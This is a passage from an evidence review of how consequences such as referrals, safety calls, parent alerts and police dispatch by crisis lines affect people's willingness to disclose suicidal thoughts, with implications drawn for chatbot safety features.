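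US Army soldiers coming home from a deployment must fill in a health assessment that goes into their medical record and can lead to a referral. Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* describes how Warner and colleagues asked 2,500 members of a brigade leaving Iraq to answer the same questions anonymously as well, and 1,712 did. On the required form, 1.2% of soldiers reported suicidal ideation, compared with 4.7% on the anonymous one. For depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the figures were 4.2% and 12.1%.

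The anonymous survey was voluntary, so troubled soldiers may have been more willing to take it, but that can't easily explain the whole gap. Even if none of the 788 soldiers who declined had suicidal thoughts, the anonymous survey's rate for all 2,500 would be about 3.2%, more than twice the rate on the required form.

The soldiers also had unusually strong reasons to deny problems. They worried about their careers and about how superiors and fellow soldiers would treat them. Many believed a worrying answer would delay their return home, though this was never official policy. The comparison therefore shows that people hide suicidal thoughts when the stakes are high, but it can't separate the effect of anonymity from that of the stakes.

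*The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015) came closer to isolating the effect of a possible referral, by comparing two measures of current suicidal thoughts in the same 789 members of the US National Guard. Participants knew that their answers to one could lead to a referral to on-site military mental health staff, and that those staff would not see their answers to the other. On the first measure, 6.0% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 9.4% on the second.

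The same study reports that 61.5% of those who admitted suicidal thoughts on the more private measure denied them on the measure that could lead to a referral. That is about 45 people, but the figure probably overstates how much people hid, because roughly 18 people did the reverse. Fear of a referral can't explain those 18 answers. Different wording or carelessness could, and would presumably also account for some of the 45. If such inconsistencies are equally common in both directions, the threat of a referral led about 27 people to hide suicidal thoughts, or a little over a third of those who admitted them privately. The researchers also did not vary the order of the two measures, so the order could have affected the answers.

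### When only the name is missing

*Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (Fear, Seddon and colleagues, 2012) tested anonymity on troops who had much less to fear. The British researchers visited UK bases in Iraq in early 2009 and alternated between two versions of a questionnaire as they handed them out. One asked for the person's name, service number and home address, and the other asked for no identifying information. All but one of the 612 people approached took part, so the result can't be due to who volunteered. The team told both groups that commanders would not see individual answers and that nobody would be referred for care.

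Probable PTSD was more common on the anonymous forms, at 4.8% compared with 1.7%. These rates represent only 15 people and 5, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. For common mental disorders, such as depression and anxiety, the rates were 22.9% and 18.1%, a gap that chance could explain. The results are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of reporting these disorders anonymously to odds twice as high. Neither measure included a question about suicide.

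The troops also said whether they agreed with statements about seeking help. On the anonymous form, 47% agreed that they would be seen as weak, compared with 34% on the named form. For "it would be too embarrassing", the figures were 42% and 33%. About 41% on each form thought that seeking help would affect their career. People who have to give their names may therefore admit to practical worries more readily than to shame. If so, asking people why they hid suicidal thoughts may make shame look less important than it is.

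A randomized trial had more confusing results. Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, mailed questionnaires to 324 male veterans of the 1991 Gulf War era who had applied for PTSD disability benefits. A third received a questionnaire with an identifying code on the front page. For another third, the code was only on the return envelope, which staff separated from the answers on arrival. The rest received an unmarked return envelope and a postcard to mail separately to show that they had replied. In all, 196 men responded.

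| Among veterans who replied | Code on questionnaire | Code on envelope | Fully anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported sexual abuse | 14.8% | 33.3% | 13.6% |
| Reported childhood physical abuse | 57.4% | 59.4% | 75.8% |
| Screened positive for depression | 50.8% | 47.8% | 35.4% |
| Screened positive for PTSD | 85.2% | 77.1% | 75.8% |
| Had a mental health visit in the past year | 54.1% | 65.2% | 33.3% |

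Only reports of childhood physical abuse rise from left to right, and chance could account for that. If privacy simply made people more honest, every kind of disclosure should rise this way. Reports of sexual abuse were highest in the middle group, and this was the only statistically significant difference in disclosure. The trial had so few men in each group that it could easily have missed a real effect, and it did not ask about suicidal thoughts.

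The bottom row suggests another explanation. Murdoch and colleagues printed a code on each man's questionnaire. It gave broad facts about him from official records, such as whether he had recently used mental health services, but did not identify him. The codes showed that the mix of men who replied differed with the level of privacy. An anonymous survey can therefore produce a higher rate of a problem because more people with that problem reply, even if no one answers more honestly.

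The PTSD row also shows the opposite of the expected pattern, with the highest rate among the men whom researchers could identify. All of them had applied for benefits that depended on having PTSD. The difference may be due to chance, but some may have wanted a government agency to know about their symptoms. Someone writing to a chatbot could similarly hope that it will alert somebody.

### Promises of confidentiality

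Clinicians usually know their patients' names, so instead of anonymity they can promise confidentiality, often with exceptions. *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) tested such promises on 562 students at three suburban high schools in California. Each student listened to one of three recordings of a visit to a doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one, promised it with conditions in another, and didn't mention it in the third. The students then filled in an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

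Without an assurance, 39% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, drug use or mental health, compared with 46.5% with either kind of assurance. The effect on seeking care was larger, with 53% willing to seek care in the future without an assurance and 67% with one.

Mentioning the exceptions to confidentiality made students less willing to return to the doctor. After the unconditional promise, 72% said they would return, compared with 62% after the conditional one and 53% when the doctor said nothing about confidentiality. The difference between 62% and 53% is small enough to be chance, but these results don't suggest that keeping quiet about the rules is better than explaining them.

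The students were imagining a visit, and they might have told a real doctor something different. The results also group mental health with sex and drugs. Suicidal thoughts are a harder case, because danger to the patient is one of the usual exceptions to a conditional promise of confidentiality. A teenager who hears that exception explained learns that the doctor may not keep suicidal thoughts secret.

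Warning adolescents that their answers may be shared appears to reduce disclosure. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues (2003), *Truth and consequences*, in which adolescents were 7% less likely to disclose suicidal thoughts if their consent form said that researchers might have to tell parents or other professionals. The size of the effect depends on whether the 7% is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. If 10% of adolescents would otherwise report suicidal thoughts, a relative drop would leave 9.3%, while a drop of seven percentage points would leave 3%.

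Announcing a milder consequence had no clear effect. *Effectiveness of emergency department-based and initiated youth suicide prevention interventions*, a systematic review, describes a 2012 trial in which researchers told some young patients, before they answered questions about suicide risk, that a staff member would follow up in person. Reported suicidal ideation differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of −0.12 to 0.38, which includes zero, though the researchers had expected these patients to report less risk. But a 20-minute talk with a trained staff member is not very threatening, so the result is weak evidence of how teenagers would respond to a warning that someone will call their parents.

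How a clinician breaks a confidence may matter as much as whether they break it. In the survey by Fox and colleagues, teenagers whose therapist had told a parent without involving the teenager were less likely to expect to disclose again. They also had worse symptoms and worse relationships with their parents. The survey can't show which came first, since therapists may act alone more often when a teenager is very unwell or the family is already in conflict. In *A Matter of Trust*, a study of minors in treatment, participants accepted that a professional might have to tell someone if a patient was a danger to themselves, but they wanted to know in advance that this could happen. Most of those whose confidence had been broken found out by chance, for instance when a parent mentioned something the young person had said only in therapy.

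### Why the explanations and the experiments differ

Without a doctor's promise, 61% of students were unwilling to disclose. The promise reduced that share by 7.5 percentage points, or about one in eight of the unwilling students. One in eight is the fairer figure to compare with the 70% of therapy clients who feared practical consequences, because that 70% is a share of only those clients who had hidden something. Comparing it with the 7.5-point effect among all students doesn't show that people exaggerate their fears.

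The same calculation gives a higher figure for the National Guard, where the threat of a referral seems to have kept a little over a third of those with suicidal thoughts from reporting them. In the Army brigade, the required form missed about three-quarters of the suicidal ideation that the anonymous survey found, assuming the survey was accurate. These figures are imprecise, but they differ so much that the effect of privacy probably varies from case to case.

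Part of the variation may come from what was at stake. The soldiers leaving Iraq thought an honest answer could harm their careers and keep them from going home, and they hid a great deal. The British troops were promised that nothing would happen to them whichever form they filled in, and giving their names made no clear difference to their reports of common mental disorders. This suggests that people care more about what a listener will do than about whether the listener knows who they are. This is tentative, because the armies, questions and sample sizes also differed, and PTSD did not follow the pattern.

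Experiments can also underestimate the effect of fear, because participants may not believe in the privacy they are offered. A recorded promise of privacy might not convince a teenager who has seen someone betray a friend's confidence, and a soldier may doubt that an anonymous survey is really anonymous. People with these doubts will go on hiding suicidal thoughts, and the researchers will record that privacy made no difference.

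Still, disbelief is unlikely to be the only reason people stay silent. On the anonymous British form, more than 40% of troops still thought that seeking help would be too embarrassing. Someone who is ashamed of wanting to die has to put the thought into words even if nobody can trace them, and someone who fears being a burden may not want to trouble even a stranger. Being asked directly and without judgment may help these people more than better privacy rules.

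The evidence about hospitals applies only partly to chatbots. A therapist can start an involuntary admission, while OpenAI's stated policy for suicidal adults goes no further than messaging a chosen contact, though users who don't know this may fear worse. The Army findings apply even less, since few people risk losing a career or a flight home over what they tell a chatbot.

The evidence about teenagers applies better to chatbots, because the teenagers surveyed by Fox and colleagues most often feared that a parent would find out, which can happen with ChatGPT's parent alerts. But they were describing conversations with a provider, often one who had asked them a direct question. A teenager using a chatbot usually has to bring up the subject unprompted, and can more easily say nothing.

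## Do people change their answers when a high score brings a phone call?

Some suicide researchers use ecological momentary assessment (EMA), in which participants answer short questions on their smartphones about their current thoughts and feelings, usually several times a day. In many of these studies, a high enough answer leads someone on the research team to call the participant. These studies resemble a monitored chatbot more closely than a therapist's office does, because participants type into a phone, often alone, and know that a worrying answer can lead a person to contact them.

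As in the app study described by Psychiatric News, people may tell a phone things they don't tell an interviewer, even when someone is monitoring their answers. *Don't Miss the Moment* (Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues, 2022) reviews 23 EMA studies of suicidal thoughts and behavior. In one four-week study, software alerted a clinician if an adolescent reported a suicide attempt, or severe ideation with intent or a plan. By phone, 71% of the adolescents reported suicidal ideation, but it came up in only 45% of the interviews afterwards. Some may have forgotten by then, and the repeated surveys gave them many more chances to report it.

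### A call at three out of five

Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, asked people directly whether they had hidden suicidal thoughts from a study like this. Their 94 participants were adults from the community who had thought about killing themselves in the past six months. For 30 days they received three surveys a day, each with four statements about suicidal ideation to rate from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). If they rated any statement 2 or higher, the app reminded them of crisis services. If they rated active ideation 3 or higher, a trained graduate student or a psychologist tried to call them within 12 hours.

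The caller asked where the participant was, in case of an emergency, and then assessed their risk. The caller told people at low risk where to find help, and people at intermediate risk made or reviewed a safety plan, which sets out what to do in a crisis. For someone at high risk, the caller would arrange an in-person emergency assessment, and could send emergency services if the participant refused to go. If a participant never picked up, the team took no further action. The researchers explained these rules before the study began, so participants knew they could avoid the conversation by ignoring the phone.

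Afterwards, 81 participants recalled having had suicidal thoughts while filling in a survey. Of these, 73% had considered altering their answers, 59% had altered them, and 32% had done so more than once. Slightly more had underreported their thoughts than had concealed them (46% vs. 39%), and about 20 people had done both.

Most of the people who hid suicidal thoughts on some surveys reported them on others. All but two of the 94 participants reported some suicidal ideation during the month. Those who admitted altering their answers reported it on an average of 53% of their surveys, compared with 41% for those who said they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. If chatbot users behave similarly, a system that considers many conversations has more chances to notice suicidal thoughts than one that relies on a single message.

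But the moments people hide may be the most important ones. PhillyVoice's *Mental health check-ins to smartphones may monitor suicide risk* (2026) describes a study of 62 veterans and active-duty troops at risk of suicide. Their highest ratings between therapy sessions predicted later suicidal thoughts better than their average ratings did. A person who answers honestly on ordinary days but plays down the worst ones would withhold much of that information.

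### Avoiding the call itself

The 49 people who had considered concealing suicidal thoughts could choose more than one reason: 80% did not want the call, 55% feared a visit from emergency services, and 33% feared involuntary hospitalization. The 46 who had considered underreporting gave similar answers (70%, 50% and 33%). A few people added other reasons, such as embarrassment, guilt, feeling like a burden or believing they were not in danger.

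Hospitalization was the main fear among Blanchard and Farber's therapy clients, but here at least 23 of the 49 cited the call rather than the hospital. Even a conversation with a trained, sympathetic stranger can put people off. So a chatbot company can't assume that users will be open just because it promises not to call the police, since users may also dislike the idea of a friend getting a text message expressing concern. Shame was not one of the listed reasons, though, so it may have mattered more than these figures suggest.

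The team completed 78 check-ins with 33 people, and none led to a police visit or hospitalization. Eighteen of the 33 made or reviewed a safety plan. The team tried to reach another 21 people, but six never replied, and 15 replied but were unavailable or did not want to talk. The team could not assess those 21, or anyone who had kept their ratings low enough to avoid a call, so the lack of emergencies among the people it reached doesn't show that nobody was in serious danger.

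Check-ins did not seem to put people at ease. Among the 17 people who completed two or more, 65% had underreported at some point, compared with 47% of the 15 who completed one. People with frequent suicidal thoughts would have had more calls and more opportunities to hide their thoughts, so the calls may not have caused the difference. Of the 12 people in the repeat group who had considered concealment, three cited fear of hospitalization, a smaller share than in the other groups. Perhaps they had learned that a call rarely leads to hospitalization but still didn't want another call, though with so few people this is only a guess.

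Participants who altered their answers were 31 years old on average, compared with 38 for those who did not. They were also more likely to have a job, which may have made calls during the day awkward. But 58% of each group had attempted suicide in the past, and the groups had similar histories of suicide plans. This study therefore gives no sign that people with a history of suicide attempts or plans are more or less likely to alter their answers. Knorr and Ammerman compared the groups on about 15 characteristics, so one or two of the weaker differences could be due to chance.

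### Did the calls help?

A visible safeguard may be worthwhile even if it leads some people to hide signs of risk, as long as it helps the people it reaches. In this study, the measured benefit was small. On a scale from 4 to 20, participants who had reported more ideation than usual averaged 4.95 on their next score if they had completed a check-in and 5.22 if they had not. After average or low scores, the check-in made no clear difference.

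Part of that 0.27-point benefit could be underreporting, because someone who has just had an unwanted call has a reason to choose lower numbers on the next survey. Among people who had been in a typical mood, positive mood was also lower after a check-in (3.90 on a scale from 2 to 10) than at comparable times without one (4.38). The call may have upset people or interrupted something pleasant, or the people who received calls may already have been having a harder day.

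Participants remembered the calls more favorably. Of the 30 who were still having suicidal thoughts when the researcher reached them, 20 said the check-ins typically reduced those thoughts at least slightly. The surveys were hours apart, so they could have missed relief that lasted only a few minutes. Average scores are also a poor measure of whether safety calls prevent deaths. If one call in a thousand does, a study with 78 check-ins will probably not detect the effect.

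Three months after the study, Knorr and Ammerman asked participants what would have made them comfortable reporting suicidal thoughts. Of the 80 who completed that survey, 43 gave a usable suggestion. Twenty-three of those 43 said they would be fully comfortable only if researchers removed certain safety measures, usually the check-in call, or made them optional.

Others found the safety measures reassuring. Seven people said that knowing about available help encouraged them to answer accurately, and three felt more comfortable because they knew the team would check in. Three wanted the option of a text message instead of a call, and six wanted a fuller explanation of the rules. Even the reminder about the 988 crisis line put one person off because of past bad experiences. Some people who made no suggestion said they already felt comfortable, so the 43 probably overrepresent people who disliked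 the procedures.

### Lowering a rating after a warning

Knorr and Ammerman relied on what people remembered and were willing to admit, whereas Bentley, Millner and colleagues (2023) had a record of people changing their answers. Their paper, *Intervening on High-Risk Responses During Ecological Momentary Assessment of Suicidal Thoughts*, reports on 198 adults and 236 adolescents recruited around the time of a hospital visit for suicidal thoughts or behavior. Participants received six surveys a day for about three months.

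The threshold was much higher here. Participants rated how strongly they intended to kill themselves that day, from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more triggered the safety procedure. The researchers had told everyone they would call if concerned, but had not revealed the cut-off. Anyone who chose 8 or more immediately saw a pop-up message saying that they would see their safety plan and might soon receive a call. They could then change the rating before submitting the survey.

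Participants lowered 22% of these high ratings below the threshold. Adults lowered 10% of theirs and adolescents 43%. The most common new rating was 7, the highest one that would not have triggered the pop-up, which suggests that people were trying to avoid the call. But one in six of the lowered ratings went to 0, and some people may have felt different after reading a message that expressed concern for them. The researchers also had no record of how often participants changed ratings that started below 8, so they could not tell how many of these changes were ordinary second thoughts.

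Lowering the rating did not cancel the alert, because the software had already notified the team. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact warning similarly gives users a chance to take back what they wrote, but the reviewer can still read the original message. The greater risk may be that users write something milder next time, or nothing at all.

Only 23 adolescents and eight adults lowered a rating, so the size of the age difference is very uncertain. The study also can't separate the effect of being young from the effect of having a parent find out. When an adolescent reported high intent, the team called a parent before calling the adolescent. Adults faced no such call, although the team could contact someone close to them if they did not respond. The result is still a reason for concern about chatbot alerts that go to parents.

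### What happened after the call

Bentley and colleagues also examined whether people reported less suicidal intent on the next survey. High ratings tend to be followed by lower ones anyway, through regression to the mean, so they looked for a break in the next ratings at the threshold for a call. People who choose 7 and people who choose 8 are probably in a similar state, but only an 8 leads to a call. If the next rating after an 8 is unexpectedly low, the call may be the reason.

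Among the 62 people who submitted at least one high rating, the next rating was 0.44 points lower than expected from the general trend, a borderline statistically significant result. The researchers found no similar drop when they repeated the analysis as if the threshold were 7 or 9. The drop could mean that the calls helped, that people were avoiding another call, or that intense suicidal intent usually passes quickly.

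To test the last explanation, they ran the same analysis backwards in time. The ratings just before a high one were also 0.47 points lower than expected. A call can't affect an answer already given, so the calls may not have caused the later drop either. Very high intent may just be brief, with lower ratings before and after it.

The drop was larger, at 1.42 points, among the 29 people who submitted exactly one high rating. That drop is less informative than it seems, because by definition nobody in this group submitted a second high rating, so their next rating had to be lower.

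The calls and pop-ups did not noticeably change how often people completed surveys. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests an unwanted call does not usually drive people away. But participants completed only 29% of their surveys overall, and earned $1 for each one. Chatbot users aren't paid to stay and can switch to another chatbot in seconds.

### Does a higher threshold reduce hiding?

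Knorr and Ammerman compare their figure of about 60% with the 22% from Bentley and colleagues, and they think their low threshold probably contributed to participants' dislike of the calls. The two percentages count different things, so they aren't good evidence that people hide less when only severe answers bring a response.

| | Knorr and Ammerman | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a call | 3 out of 5 on active ideation | 8 out of 10 on intent to die that day |
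| How researchers identified hiding | Participants admitted it afterwards | Participants lowered a rating after a pop-up |
| Main figure | 59% of 81 people | 22% of high ratings |
| Share of all participants who hid | 51% of 94 | 7% of 434 |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because most of the 434 people never chose a rating of 8 or more, so they never saw the pop-up. Of the 84 who did, 31 (37%) lowered a rating at least once. The 37% still leaves out anyone who would have rated themselves 8 or more but chose a lower number from the start, whereas the 59% includes people who did the equivalent. The true rates of hiding could therefore be much closer than 22% and 59%, or even the same.

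A higher threshold might still reduce hiding. The team in the 94-person study tried to reach 54 participants, some of whom may have been having thoughts they had lived with for years. Three participants said they had considered concealment because they did not believe they were a danger to themselves. A call might seem pointless to them, and they would have less reason to hide if moderate answers didn't prompt one. But a higher threshold would also miss people whose moderate answers concealed something worse. Researchers would have to randomly assign different thresholds within the same study to find out whether the threshold matters.

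### Would they have hidden anyway?

Neither study had a comparison group whose answers nobody monitored. Some of the 59% might have played down their thoughts in any survey, out of shame or habit. The reasons they gave suggest that the calls mattered, but don't show how many people would have been honest without the calls.

A randomized experiment tested this and found no effect. In *Examining the effects of response monitoring instructions on endorsements of suicidal ideation* (2024), researchers told some of 555 undergraduates that they would monitor the answers and follow up with students at high risk, and told the rest that the survey was anonymous. The two groups reported similar levels of suicidal ideation. When the researchers later told the monitored group that the next survey would be anonymous, that group's answers did not change noticeably compared with the other group's.

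This is good evidence that a monitoring notice doesn't make students in general much less open. It is weaker evidence about people in danger, because most undergraduates have no serious suicidal thoughts to hide, and the average across 555 students could stay the same even if a few suicidal students changed their answers. The students also answered only two surveys, while the EMA participants had weeks to learn what a high rating would lead to.

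The 59% figure also relies on people's memories, which could make it too low. Eleven people who had reported suicidal ideation on a phone survey did not recall doing so when Knorr and Ammerman asked them later. The figure could also be too low because others were unwilling to admit that they had misled the researchers, or because people who strongly objected to the safety calls declined to take part.

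The biggest difference from a chatbot is that participants answered with a number. They could change a 3 to a 2 with one tap, and may have quickly worked out that the number mattered. Chatbot users may find it harder to disguise despair throughout a long conversation, though they can more easily avoid the subject. The 59% therefore shows that many people will hide suicidal thoughts to avoid a fairly mild intervention, but it doesn't predict how many chatbot users would.

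### Studies in which nobody is watching

Some researchers avoid the problem by telling participants that nobody will monitor their answers. Bentley and colleagues cite an expert panel in which about 90% agreed that researchers should review incoming answers at least every weekday and respond to signs of risk. They also cite a review showing that nearly 40% of studies don't do this.

Stanley, Itzhaky and Oquendo (2021), in *Identifying Neurobiological Underpinnings of Two Suicidal Subtypes*, explain why their team chose not to call participants whenever their suicidal thoughts rose. These thoughts often rise sharply and soon fade, so a call after every rise could cause unnecessary emergency room visits and change how people answer. Participants could call a psychiatrist at any hour, and each had an assigned psychiatrist throughout the study. A chatbot company that stopped monitoring would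 not have that backup.

In a German study, *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had answered surveys for up to six months after leaving a psychiatric hospital. The team had told them that nobody would monitor their answers. One man attempted suicide twice during the study. He had planned both attempts for days, and he recalled reporting beforehand that he was highly suicidal. Someone monitoring his answers might have had time to call him, but he may have answered honestly because he knew that nobody would call.

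Another participant had kept suicidal thoughts from his husband, knowing his husband would do everything he could to stop him. Spangenberg and colleagues suggest that people who have decided to die might deliberately skip surveys if they knew a high answer would bring help. They could not test this, since nobody was monitoring their participants. Some did stop answering during a crisis anyway, because they felt detached from reality or no longer cared about the survey. Monitoring what people write would not detect those who stop answering, although a missed survey can prompt a researcher to call. Silence is a less useful warning sign for a chatbot, because users stop writing for many harmless reasons.

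Several interviewees felt supported by the surveys even though nobody was reading their answers. One, who had no therapist at the time, said it helped to know that the people who had made the app were "somewhere out there". That comfort could be dangerous if it led someone to expect a rescue. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of suicidal ideation and behavior in trials*, Kleiman advises researchers who don't monitor answers to say so clearly at the start and to remind participants throughout the study.

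## Do people hold back from crisis lines that can send the police?

In the phone studies, the usual consequence of a high rating was an unwelcome call. A US crisis line can go further and send the police to a caller's home. Chatbots often recommend such a line to suicidal users, as ChatGPT did with Sophie Rottenberg, and that advice is less useful if people are afraid to call.

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a network of more than 200 local centers that answer calls, texts and chats. It began in 2005 as the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, with a longer phone number. The network has received 23.3 million contacts since the three-digit number launched in July 2022, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

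### How a call can end with the police

The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010) set out the network's first common rules for such calls, which applied to every center from January 31, 2012. It defines a caller as at imminent risk if the counselor believes the caller is likely to kill or seriously harm themselves unless someone acts urgently. The definition deliberately has no time limit. In the policy's example, a woman who says she will end her life on her birthday that week may be at imminent risk even if she is in no danger for the next 24 hours.

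The counselor starts with active engagement, which means building enough trust for the caller to help plan their own safety. The policy paper warns against talking only about reasons for living, because this can lead callers to hide their wish to die. If the danger remains, the counselor looks for the least invasive step that would keep the caller safe, such as having a relative stay with them or a mobile crisis team of mental health workers visit.

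Active rescue means sending emergency services to a person at imminent risk, with or without their consent. Counselors should do this without consent only as a last resort, when a caller cannot or will not accept a less invasive option. But if a suicide attempt has already begun, counselors must get medical help as soon as possible, even without consent.

The network had a strong reason to require this. In 2003 and 2004, researchers listened to 2,611 calls and identified 33 in which a suicide attempt was clearly in progress. Counselors sent emergency services in only six of those cases. In another, the caller apparently lost consciousness and the counselor hung up without sending anyone.

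Even so, a minority in the crisis line community objected to requiring rescue without consent. The people who wrote the policy replied that suicidal people are usually ambivalent about dying, that a crisis narrows their thinking, and that a suicide also harms others. They also argued that anyone who calls a suicide prevention line implicitly gives it some responsibility for their safety. But callers can't have accepted this if they don't know what the line may do. The argument is even weaker for chatbots, since someone who opens one for help with homework has not chosen a suicide prevention service.

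In December 2022 the network replaced the policy and dropped the term "active rescue". Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, that the new version differed little in practice. Aubel, Lund and colleagues (2026) write in *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* that counselors must still start an emergency intervention if a person is at imminent risk and gentler measures have failed.

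### How often counselors send help

Crisis line counselors rarely send emergency services. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, analyzed nearly 2 million calls from 2019 through 2023 for Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs 988. Counselors sent emergency services, with or without consent, on about 2% of those calls, CBS News reported, though only some centers supplied data. Crisis Now's *Crisis Line Imminent Risk Data* (2025) puts the share at 1.9% of 5.3 million calls, but some of its samples date back to 2007. Today's share could be different, especially since 988 also aims to reach people who are not suicidal.

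The 2% is an average over all callers, so it is a poor guide to the risk for someone deciding whether to mention a suicide plan. Studies of callers at imminent risk are a better guide. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) covers 491 calls from 2012 in which counselors at eight centers judged the caller to be at imminent risk. In Becker's Behavioral Health, *2% of 988 calls require 'invasive intervention'* gives figures from Drapeau's paper for 38 centers in 2020 and 2021.

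| Type of call | Emergency services sent with consent | Sent without consent |
|---|---|---|
| All calls to 38 centers (Becker's Behavioral Health) | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Imminent risk, 2019–2023 (CBS News) | about 25% | about 25% |
| Imminent risk, 2012 (Gould and colleagues) | 19% | 25% |
| Attempt in progress, 2012 (Gould and colleagues) | 30% | 47% |

A caller at imminent risk therefore has roughly a one in four chance that the counselor will send emergency services against their wishes. Officials can truthfully call this rare because it happens on only 0.7% to 1% of all calls, but a person with a plan can still reasonably expect it. If these older rates still held, it would have happened about 110,000 to 160,000 times in the 15.8 million calls since 2022 that KFF counts.

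Callers can't choose who answers, and they would find it hard to predict what their counselor will do. In a 2007 sample of four centers, the share of calls leading to a rescue ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Gould and colleagues found that volunteers intervened without consent on 43% of imminent-risk calls, compared with 24% for paid staff, though the volunteers may have had harder calls.

Who receives these visits is less clear. Goldman, Elser and colleagues (2025) examined 3,538 calls that Georgia's statewide crisis line transferred to 911 between 2016 and 2018, before 988 existed. Of the 3,132 callers, 53% were male and 53% were Black. Young people made 11% of the calls. Danger to the caller was the reason for 58% of the transfers, and the reasons differed by race. These percentages do not show whether counselors were more likely to transfer Black callers, because that depends on what share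 of the line's other callers were Black.

Where a caller lives also affects whether counselors send the police. The 2010 policy paper cites earlier data on more than 500,000 calls to Georgia's line. When counselors sent help to someone at imminent risk, they were five times more likely to send law enforcement in areas without mobile crisis teams.

### Who stays away

Ueda, Heflin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,894 US adults aged 18 to 50 online in early 2024 for *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises*. About half (49.6%) were concerned that 988 would send law enforcement, 47.7% that they would be forced to go to a hospital, and a third that they would end up in jail. Respondents chose from a list, which may have suggested worries they would not have raised themselves. The researchers also deliberately recruited more members of racial minorities, so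 the percentages do not describe the whole country.

The survey included 277 people who had thought about killing themselves at least sometimes in the past year. After reading a description of 988, 58% of them said they were likely to use it in a crisis, compared with 74% of the other respondents. The 277 were also more likely to fear the police, with odds about 40% higher after adjustment for other differences. The survey can't show that this fear caused their reluctance. Some may have called before and found the line unhelpful, and others may prefer to tell nobody.

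Ueda and colleagues describe many of the concerns as unfounded or extremely rare, and recommend correcting misconceptions. That should reassure the half of respondents who worried about a bill, since the service is free. It may do less to ease fear of the police or forced hospitalization, because both do sometimes happen. Respondents who had already heard of 988 were just as worried about these as those who had not, though they were less worried about jail and charges.

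In the California study, Aubel and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 3,531 adults in November 2024, and 71.5% said they were likely to contact 988 if they or someone they knew was in crisis. The researchers asked only the first 250 what would influence that decision. Of these, 71% said it was very important to know that mental health professionals would go to the scene if someone was at imminent risk, and 62% said the same about knowing that the person would not be taken to jail. Forced hospitalization mattered less, and 18% said avoiding it was not important at all.

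Many people therefore seem to want someone to come, if it is the right person. But the California respondents may have been imagining a call about a relative, and a forced hospital stay is easier to accept for someone else. The survey also did not ask whether they were suicidal themselves.

People don't always do what they say they would. Aubel and colleagues cite a 2023 national survey in which adults with serious psychological distress were slightly less likely than adults with no distress to say they were "very likely" to use 988 in the future (22% vs. 26%). Yet 6% of the distressed group had already used it for themselves, compared with 0.2% of those with no distress. Fear evidently doesn't keep everyone away, though we can't tell from these figures how many more would have called if they hadn't been afraid.

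Concerns other than the police also deter people from using crisis lines. In another survey that Aubel and colleagues describe, respondents aged 13 to 34 worried more than people over 48 about police, hospitals and costs. Even more of the younger group worried about opening up to a stranger or not being understood. People may feel less of that discomfort with a chatbot, which could help explain why someone like Rottenberg would confide in one but not call the number it gave her.

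Trans people may be especially reluctant. Trans Lifeline's *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* reports the organization's 2015 survey of about 800 trans people. Trans Lifeline runs a peer support line and opposes rescue without consent. About 70% of respondents had never called a suicide hotline, and more than half of those, or at least 35% of all respondents, said they felt unsafe calling one in a crisis.

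About a quarter of respondents to the same survey said they had dealt with police or emergency staff because of a crisis call. If only 30% had ever called a hotline, that would be most callers, a far higher rate than any in the network's own data. The quarter may refer only to people who had called, or it may include calls that other people made about them. The survey is better evidence that many trans people distrust hotlines than of how often hotlines send the police.

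### Callers who choose their words

People who do call may still be guarded. Although it made rescue compulsory, the 2010 policy acknowledged that fear of the police can prevent people from feeling safe in discussing suicidal thoughts, even with crisis line staff. Its only direct evidence was a complaint from one participant in a focus group of suicide attempt survivors that people "want to call the police right away".

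Mad in America asked hotline users about this in 2022 and later passed the results to Trans Lifeline. Of the 43 respondents, 20 named police intervention or violence as a risk of calling, the most commonly named risk. Ten feared forced psychiatric treatment. Some said they could not be honest on calls and felt they had to lie or convince the counselor that they would be fine. One respondent did not know what might lead staff to contact the police. Someone that unsure may hold back even mild thoughts.

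These 43 people chose to answer a survey on a website that campaigns against non-consensual intervention, so the percentages can't be generalized to all callers. But the answers show that some people call a crisis line and then hide how much danger they are in. Several who had been rescued without their consent said they had become more hesitant to discuss suicidal thoughts with anyone, including friends and family. One no longer trusted any hotline, even Trans Lifeline.

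*Patterns of Signs That Telephone Crisis Support Workers Associate with Suicide Risk* points out that phone counselors often depend on callers to say that they are suicidal, which makes it a serious problem when callers hide it. The paper also cites research suggesting that suicidal people may find it harder to identify and describe their emotions. If so, some callers who seem guarded may just be unable to explain how they feel.

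Counselors learned very little in 53 of the calls that Gould and colleagues studied. They nearly always knew that the caller had expressed an intent to die, but in 89% of these calls they could not say whether the caller felt alone, and in 98% they could not say whether the caller felt trapped. Fear of the police may have kept some of these callers from saying more. However, more than a third of them were in the middle of a suicide attempt and may have been unable to answer questions.

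Saying little did not protect callers from intervention. Counselors intervened without consent on 54% of the calls when the caller engaged little or not at all, compared with 18% when the caller engaged more. The callers who engaged least may have been in the most danger, but a counselor who can't get answers also has fewer alternatives to sending someone.

### What callers gain

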